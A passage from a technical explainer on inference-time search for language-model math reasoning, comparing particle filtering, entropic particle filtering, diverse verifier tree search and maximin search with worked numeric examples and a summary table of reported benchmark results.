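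The random draw protects low-scored prefixes only if the weights are fairly even. Suppose one of eight particles has a PRM score of 0.99 and the other seven score 0.80. If the search uses these scores directly as $w_i$, the top particle gets about 15% of the draws, compared with 12.5% under equal weights. If it instead converts the scores to log-odds and exponentiates them, the weights become 99 and 4, and the top particle gets 78%.

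*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of collapse happens in practice. PRM scores for unfinished MATH500 solutions were consistently higher than the rate at which the generator completed them correctly. Early in a search, a few particles took most of the weight, and later solutions descended from those few.

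They measure the collapse by the *effective sample size*. If $w_i$ now stands for particle $i$'s share of the draws, this is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $N$ when all particles have equal weight and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For eight particles, one with weight 99 and seven with weight 4, it is 1.6. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose with the effective sample size, but easier problems could raise both.

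*Entropic particle filtering* flattens the weights when the effective sample size drops to half of $N$ or less. It divides the scores by a temperature before applying the exponential:

$$\text{temperature} = \frac{N}{\text{ESS}}\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right),$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number. In the example, a tenth of the way through the search, the temperature would be 4.4 and the top particle's share would fall from 78% to 23%. The method applies only during the first half of the steps, when PRM scores are least reliable, and then returns to ordinary resampling.

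Entropic particle filtering also uses *systematic resampling*, which spaces the draws evenly along the list of weights instead of making each draw independently. When eight particles have equal weights, this keeps all eight, whereas eight independent draws keep only 5.25 different ones on average.

The gains from entropic filtering vary by model and benchmark. Giannone and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 128 MATH500 problems, and it solved 66.4% with entropic filtering and 60.2% with ordinary particle filtering. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the two methods differed by one problem. On AIME 2025, averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 particles, the larger model scored 25.1% with entropic filtering and 19.8% without it. On AIME 2024, it scored 21.0% with entropic filtering and 21.6% without it.

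They say entropic filtering's advantage is greatest with few particles, but their AIME results for these two generators suggest the reverse within the range tested. On both exams, entropic filtering did better relative to ordinary filtering when the average gave more weight to larger budgets. When the average gave more weight to small budgets, entropic filtering did worse than ordinary filtering on AIME 2024 for both generators.

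With the optional look-ahead, the generator writes a trial next step for each particle. The search multiplies the particle's weight by the trial step's PRM score, then discards it. Across the same budgets, look-ahead raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on AIME 2025 from 20.8% to 23.0%. While in use, look-ahead roughly doubles the text the generator writes, but with a quarter to half as many particles, it matched entropic filtering without look-ahead on AIME 2024.

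Effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread, not how different the solutions are. Eight copies of one prefix with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8 but no path diversity. The lengths of the finished solutions are slightly better evidence of diversity. On the AIME problems, ordinary filtering produced mostly short solutions, while entropic filtering produced one group of short solutions and another of much longer ones. The longer group suggests that some different lines of reasoning survived, but longer solutions aren't necessarily rarer or more often correct.

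### Separate trees

Beam search ranks all candidates together, so continuations of one prefix can fill every place in the beam. *Diverse verifier tree search* prevents this by dividing the search into independent subtrees. Each prefix competes only with others in its own subtree, and every subtree continues to the end of the search.

Splitting the search into subtrees can save a sound prefix that the PRM scores too low, but it can also drop one that beam search would keep. Suppose the search keeps two of eight prefixes, and the only one that can lead to the right answer ranks third. Beam search drops it. If the search splits the eight at random into two subtrees of four and keeps the best of each, that prefix survives when both higher-ranked ones are in the other subtree, which happens 29% of the time. If the prefix ranks second, beam search always keeps it, but the split search keeps it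 only 57% of the time.

Separate subtrees can still follow the same reasoning. If the generator produces a particular first step 60% of the time, two subtrees that sample their first steps independently will both start with it in 36% of runs. But separate subtrees do preserve several independent attempts, which beam search can quickly lose.

In the comparison by Puri and colleagues, diverse verifier tree search beat both best-of-64 and the weighted vote for every generator on MATH500. Its margin over the weighted vote was 0.6 to 6.7 points. They left out ordinary beam search, citing earlier work that found it less accurate at budgets above 16. Particle filtering was more efficient than the tree search, and with Llama-3.1-8B it needed 8 particles to match the tree search at a budget of 128.

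### A penalty on similar prefixes

Joo and Klabjan address duplication directly with *maximin search*. At each cut, it chooses the set $S$ of prefixes that maximizes

$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is a prefix's PRM score and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes, from 0 to 1. The similarity comes from a numerical representation of each prefix, such as the PRM's last hidden state. $B$ sets the strength of the penalty, and with $B = 0$ the method is ordinary beam search.

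Suppose two near copies of a prefix score 0.90 and 0.88 and have a similarity of 0.95. A different prefix scores 0.70 and has a similarity of 0.10 to the higher-scoring copy. Beam search with a width of two keeps both copies. With $B = 0.5$, maximin search keeps the higher-scoring copy and the different prefix, because that pair scores 0.86 after the penalty and the two copies score 0.79. With $B = 0.2$, maximin search keeps both copies.

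The name comes from a worst-case argument. If similar prefixes have similar PRM errors, and $B$ bounds a measure of the errors' size, then the true total value of the chosen prefixes is at least this penalized total, so the search maximizes the guaranteed minimum.

Maximin search penalizes a step for being similar to others in the chosen set, not for being common. Common steps should still lose the most places in that set, because the generator produces more near copies of them. An unusual prefix still needs a reasonable score to be kept, and some of the prefixes the search keeps will differ from the others because they are wrong.

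Joo and Klabjan report that the method improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average and outperformed other outcome-level and step-level methods in 14 of 16 settings. The method doesn't require retraining the generator or PRM, but setting $B$ properly requires prefixes with known true values. Without them, the method estimates $B$ from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution.

### Varied candidates from the generator

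All these rules choose among candidates the generator proposes. Vector Policy Optimization (2026) instead trains the generator to produce more varied candidates. If such training raised the share of correct solutions on a hard problem from 0.5% to 2%, the chance of getting at least one correct solution in 128 samples would rise from 47% to 92%.

Temperature tests by Li and colleagues suggest that extra variety can also hurt best-of-N. Voting handles scattered errors better, but it would probably still miss a correct answer that made up 2% of the samples if one wrong answer was common. The hardest problems therefore require both varied generation and selection by score, with a scorer that is accurate on unusual solutions.

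### The methods side by side

| Method | What it changes | Effect on common answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | Final choice | Favors them unless their scores are much lower | Up to 11 points above best-of-128 on MATH500 with a general ORM, but under 2 points above best-of-64 with a math PRM |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | Final choice | Favors them, less so with larger draws | Beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations |
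| CRISP | Final choice and later samples | Favors leading answers and generates more from their openings | 76% on MATH against 61% for best-of-N with Qwen2.5-3B and a PRM, but below a majority vote with Llama and an ORM |
| Soft best-of-N | Strength of selection | Keeps more of the generator's own mix | Follows from the formula |
| Caution | Scores | Favors familiar-looking solutions, whatever their answers | 81.1% on GSM8K against 71.5% for best-of-512 |
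| Particle filtering | Pruning | Gives low-scored prefixes a chance, but can collapse onto a few | Highest MATH500 accuracy for all four generators |
| Entropic particle filtering | Pruning | Keeps more prefixes early in the search | 25.1% against 19.8% on AIME 2025, but no gain on AIME 2024, with Qwen2.5-7B |
| Diverse verifier tree search | Pruning | Stops one prefix from taking every place | 0.6 to 6.7 points above the weighted vote on MATH500 |
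| Maximin search | Pruning | Penalizes near copies, which common steps produce most often | Outperformed other methods in 14 of 16 settings |
| More varied candidates | Generator or its prompt | Lowers their share of the pool | Trained lists of ideas doubled coverage in the experiment by Labiad and colleagues |
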